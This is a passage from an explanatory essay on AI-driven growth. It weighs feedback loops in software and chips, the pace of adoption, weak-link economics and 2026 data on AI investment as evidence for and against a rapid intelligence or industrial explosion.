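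| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | Ten-trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 65% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% | A further hundred-thousandfold on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots, and any improvement in their design increases that number further, whereas ideas for better software may run out. These probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, which would probably affect chip factories more than software.

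Production time slows the chip technology loop. A factory can begin to print a new design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Until then, most AI still runs on the old chips.

Step 3b needs more argument for some types of explosion than for others. A software explosion could happen inside a few data centres while the rest of the world stayed much the same, so someone would still have to explain how the new intelligence would spread to hospitals, farms and factories. An explosion that depended on chip production would need robots to mine materials and build factories before machine intelligence rose very far, so much of the physical economy would already be changing, and steps 3a and 3b would happen together.

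Forethought also expects the types of explosion to distribute power differently. A software explosion would favour whoever owned the best algorithms and the existing chips, most likely in the United States. An explosion that included chip production would spread power more widely and could favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

### Why adoption may be slow

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They therefore reject the "soon" in step 3b more than the claim that AI will transform the world.

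In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases within a short time. An obvious objection is that drugs have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree, but think we also have to ask whether drug testing itself can be made faster, perhaps with computer simulations.

Clinical trials delay new drugs more than they limit their number. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery instant, the first drug arrives after eight years instead of 12, a modest gain. But if AI discovers a thousand good drugs in the first year, and there is enough money and staff to test them all at once, all thousand arrive eight years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect fixed delays to postpone a technology explosion, not prevent it.

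The view that adoption sets the pace comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They found that fields where mistakes are dangerous used methods decades behind the latest research, mostly simple statistical models with a few hand-chosen inputs. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In slides based on this work, Narayanan puts the timescale for AI's transformative effects at "over decades".

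The sepsis tool failed because it was not good enough. A far more intelligent system might not have the same problem, but hospitals would still need time to find out whether it was reliable. The stronger reply is that adoption can be very fast where the users are experts and mistakes do little harm, as with coding at Anthropic. AI research could therefore accelerate quickly while its results spread slowly in places like hospitals.

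Competition might also make slow adopters less important. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single country willing to waive its permit rules could soon have most of the world's industry. For example, a country with 5 per cent of world industry that doubled its output every two and a half years, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, would have half of the total after about 12 years. But the country would need to import or produce enough materials and machinery, and other countries might try to stop it.

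### What the last human tasks can hold back

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that growth would explode. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) build on William Baumol's idea that when productivity rises quickly in one sector, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The sectors that improve slowly then make up more of the economy, and growth comes to depend on what is essential but hard to improve.

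Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks, x₁ to x₁₀₀, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Then

total output = 100 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀)

Every task starts at 1, so total output is also 1. If machines then do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities, the terms for those tasks fall to zero, and the remaining human tasks set a ceiling on output. The ceiling is much higher if the people the machines replace move to the remaining tasks.

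| Tasks that machines do | Ceiling if displaced workers stop working | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | None | None |

The first row resembles an example from a talk by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of the talk, software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. This is a reason to doubt that superhuman programming alone would transform the economy.

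The lower rows support the sceptic's case less. Even when ten tasks out of 100 severely hold back output, it could still rise a hundredfold. Growth would average about 10 per cent a year if that took 50 years, and almost 60 per cent if it took ten. Radical change is therefore still possible despite weak links, but its speed depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining work.

Aghion and colleagues show that automation can continue for ever without economic growth accelerating. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate. In the 100-task example, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2 per cent, close to the usual rate in rich countries. In Aghion and colleagues' own illustration, workers continue to earn around two thirds of national income even though machines eventually do nearly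 everything, because the few tasks left to humans have become so valuable.

The argument has some historical support. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall US productivity growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use historical data to estimate how fast automation might proceed. In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 per cent a year by 2040.

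Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that this is too slow and predicts at least 30 per cent by then. The blog post disputes the assumption that production requires a fixed set of tasks, because businesses can sometimes avoid a slow task altogether. Cars replaced horses, for example, without anyone having to automate stable work. In the 100-task example, growth of 13 per cent requires machines to take over about 6 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and 30 per cent requires about 12 per cent. Such a small difference in the speed of automation would be hard to predict from the past.

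Weak links might even make some kinds of change happen sooner. Jones points out that if every link is essential, damaging one can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An AI that could add only 2 per cent to output by writing software might therefore do far more damage than that by breaking software. Step 3b includes change for the worse, which requires much less automation than change for the better.

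### The evidence from the economy in 2026

The clearest economic effect of AI so far is the money that companies are spending on it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned US data centres will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. This would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways, electrification or motorways when it built them.

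Spending on AI has risen by much more than it has added to US output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but by his estimate it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to US output. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, GDP was about 0.6 per cent higher.

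These numbers provide little evidence about step 3b because they measure spending on building AI, not what people achieve by using it. Even if every new data centre turned out to be useless, building them would still have raised GDP by the same amount. Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains. He thinks there are signs of a small increase, but calls them debatable.

Revenue is a little more informative, since it shows what customers will pay for the results. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, and thought it would have to reach $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. Investors are therefore betting that AI will be used much more than it is today, and they could be wrong.

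Even good data on productivity would be a weak test of step 3b, which is about what happens after machine intelligence has risen far above the human level. Today's data come from businesses using systems that still need supervision. The small effect so far is evidence that adoption takes time, which supports Kapoor and his co-authors, but it doesn't show how fast businesses would adopt a system that could manage its own introduction.

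GDP could also miss part of a transformation because of the effect Baumol described. Farming, for example, has become so productive that it now makes up less than 1 per cent of the US economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore find physical growth easier to measure. A sharp rise in the number of robots, factories and power stations would be a clearer sign of an industrial explosion than a change in GDP.

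### Transformation without an explosion

The world could also change radically without an intelligence explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's case against an explosion on his blog, is unsure whether one will happen and doubts that the question matters much in practice. He argues that AI is already superhuman in many respects and is improving quickly, so "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way.

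MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario supports him. In it, there is no software feedback loop and the computing power used to train models has stopped growing, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold in a decade because developers make existing abilities cheaper to run and buy more chips to run them on. This much additional thinking could count as a rapid rise in machine ability even if no single machine became much more intelligent. But it would not be an explosion in Good's sense, since the machines would not have to design better machines.

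An industrial explosion could happen even if machines never became more intelligent than people. If robots could do nearly all human work at a low enough cost, they could build more robots and factories. Slower change could also be radical by past standards. In the fastest scenario of Jones and Tonetti, who emphasise the limits on growth, the economy would be growing fast enough to double in less than six years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth.

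Rejecting step 3a is therefore not enough to conclude that the world will stay much as it is. The three-step argument has a second route from step two to radical change, which does not depend on recursive self-improvement. However, this route requires machines to match people at almost everything involved in production, including physical work, or the remaining tasks will hold back growth. An intelligence explosion would require them to match people only at AI research. The second route would also not lead to a singularity in the core sense, but to something closer to what Kurzweil's school calls accelerating change.

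Smith may be right that AI will transform the world in either case, but an explosion would leave much less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed the Americans would have chosen a very different and far riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.
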